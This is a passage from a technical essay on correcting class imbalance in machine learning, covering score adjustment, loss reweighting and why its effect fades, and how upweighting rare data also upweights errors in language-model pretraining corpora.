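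The correction follows from Bayes' rule, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) sets out. The probability of a class given a photograph is proportional to how well the photograph fits the class, multiplied by how common the class is. Dividing by the class's share of the training data removes the second factor. This is appropriate when the classes will be equally common in use, or when errors on every class matter equally. In a competition to identify snakes, for example, the training set had 6,472 images of the most common species and 5 of the rarest, but the scoring weighted every species equally. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes using score adjustment there. At full strength, an adjusted network picks the rarest species over the most common one unless the common one's probability before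 adjustment is more than about 1,294 times as high.

A builder can also apply the correction during training by adding τ log π_y to each class's score in the loss. This lowers the scores of rare classes most, so to reach the same loss, the network must learn larger scores for them.

Score adjustment assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption is doubtful for rare classes. Five images of a snake are unlikely to cover its range of colours, ages and poses, and adjusting scores can't add the missing variety.

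Corrections can also overshoot. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares them on a version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class has 100 times as many images as its rarest. All three rows below also use the paper's own method of altering the training images.

| Correction | All classes | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
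| Score adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Using both corrected for the same imbalance twice. Compared with score adjustment alone, rare classes gained 5.3 percentage points and common classes lost 13.7.

The number of training images in each class may not be the best basis for a correction, because a network's preference for a class can differ from that class's share of the data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the preference from the trained network's predictions and corrects for that. This correction raised the accuracy of a range of existing methods by 0.22 to 1.67 percentage points on two large image collections.

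Few of these methods carry over easily to facts in text. A program can count the photographs of each species, but nobody has a complete list of the facts in a web crawl and how many documents state each one. Builders of language models therefore tend to weight whole sources. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), GPT-3's training gave extra weight to high-quality parts of its data.

Even with perfect counts, flattening wouldn't resolve a conflict between claims. In the earlier example with 90 documents for X and 10 for Y, dividing each answer's probability by its share of the documents gives a tie. The frequencies were the model's only evidence on this question, and the correction removes that evidence whether the majority was right or wrong.

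### When loss weights stop working

Loss weighting can also lose most of its effect as training continues, as Byrd and Lipton (2018) showed in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* for networks that fit all their training data. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks with most of these weights were indistinguishable from an unweighted one.

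The same happened with BERT, a language model trained to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the most extreme weights, however, the effect took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so weights can still matter in ordinary use.

The form of the loss explains why the effect fades. Let m be an example's margin, which is how far the score of the correct class exceeds that of the other. When m is large, the cross-entropy loss is approximately e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

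w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5, which is a large change when the margin is 2. But the loss never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering it by increasing all the margins. Once they are in the hundreds, a shift of 5.5 has little effect.

For a linear classifier, the boundary between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, whatever their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explain this effect and extend the explanation to some deep networks.

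Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect on the total loss as putting three copies of it in the data, so the argument also applies to exact duplicates. If a network separates its training data and trains for long enough, extra copies of the same photographs should eventually make no difference to the decision boundary.

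The number of different photographs in each class does affect the network's predictions. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog photographs from the training data, the network labelled more test images as the class with more photographs, and weighting the loss didn't correct this. New examples can fall in parts of the input space that the training data didn't cover, while copies and weights only add emphasis to parts it already covers.

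Regularisation that penalises large parameter values restored part of the weights' effect, because it stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, has no such penalty and didn't restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton consider the penalty an awkward remedy, because the strength of a correction for class frequency then depends on an unrelated setting.

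Wang and colleagues replied that the problem comes from the loss function, not from large networks as such. They replaced the exponential tail of the loss with one that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/m^α, where m is the margin. Giving an example a weight w then has the same effect as dividing its margin by w^(1/α), and this effect doesn't fade as margins grow. On image datasets, the weighted version of this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. They add that in the ordinary loss, corrections to the scores fade just as weights do, unless training stops early or includes regularisation.

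Later papers examine cases in which ordinary weights do work. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models early training, before the effect of the weights fades. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only the last layer of a network, when that layer has too few adjustable parameters to fit every example. The weights then determine which errors the network makes.

Pretraining a language model is closer to that last case, at least where documents contradict each other. If the text doesn't show which documents give X and which give Y, no set of parameters can predict both answers with certainty, and the margins can't grow without limit. Giving each of the ten documents with Y a weight of 9 makes the total weight of the two answers equal. The loss is then lowest when the model assigns each answer a probability of 0.5, however long training continues.

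Byrd and Lipton also tested contradictory data by giving 5% of the images in each class the wrong label, and weights still had surprisingly little effect. But every image was different, so the network could memorise each wrong label separately. Weights should therefore keep their effect only on conflicts that a model can't resolve by memorising. None of these studies tested that prediction on a large language model.

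### More weight for the rare includes more weight for errors

All these methods treat rare errors the same way as rare truths. Suppose a dataset contains 990 statements of common claims, 2% of them wrong, and 10 statements of rare claims, 30% of them wrong, so that about 2.3% of all the statements are wrong. Repeating each rare statement ten times raises the number of correct rare statements from 7 to 70, but also the number of wrong ones from 3 to 30. About 4.6% of the new dataset is then wrong, twice the original share. This may still be worthwhile for someone who needs the rare facts, because nearly all the added errors concern subjects the model would otherwise know little about.

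The figures also assume that errors are more common among rare claims, which is true of only some collections. Deduplicated web text fits the assumption fairly well, judging by the advertisements and keyword lists that Penedo and colleagues found, but a collection of specialist journals may not. The right amount of extra weight therefore depends on the error rate, which can't be determined from the counts.

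Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, divide the long tail into small classes, unusual but valid examples, and noise such as wrong labels. They argue that current methods often confuse the last two. As a result, suppressing noise also discards valid examples, and giving more weight to everything rare can strengthen rare spurious correlations.

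Besides frequency, builders already use ratings of each document's quality. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier on the scores and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, and models trained on them did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But they instructed Llama 3 to score pages for coherence, clarity and relevance to school subjects, not for accuracy, so a well-organised lesson that teaches a misconception could score highly.

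The rating also lowers the weight of some rare text. On a collection of tweets in African American English, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 575, compared with 247 for one trained on FineWeb. Such tweets have little educational value by the classifier's standard, but they are valid examples of how people write.

Builders need other evidence to judge correctness, which they can get by checking a claim against a trusted reference, tracing documents to their original sources, or comparing a source's other claims with what is known. If a builder could trace the 90 independently worded wrong pages to a single press release, the pages would count as one source, even though MinHash treats them as 90 documents. Deduplication can make that tracing harder. Lee and colleagues warn that the line crediting a source is often identical across many documents, so removing repeated strings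 may delete the credit and leave the claim.
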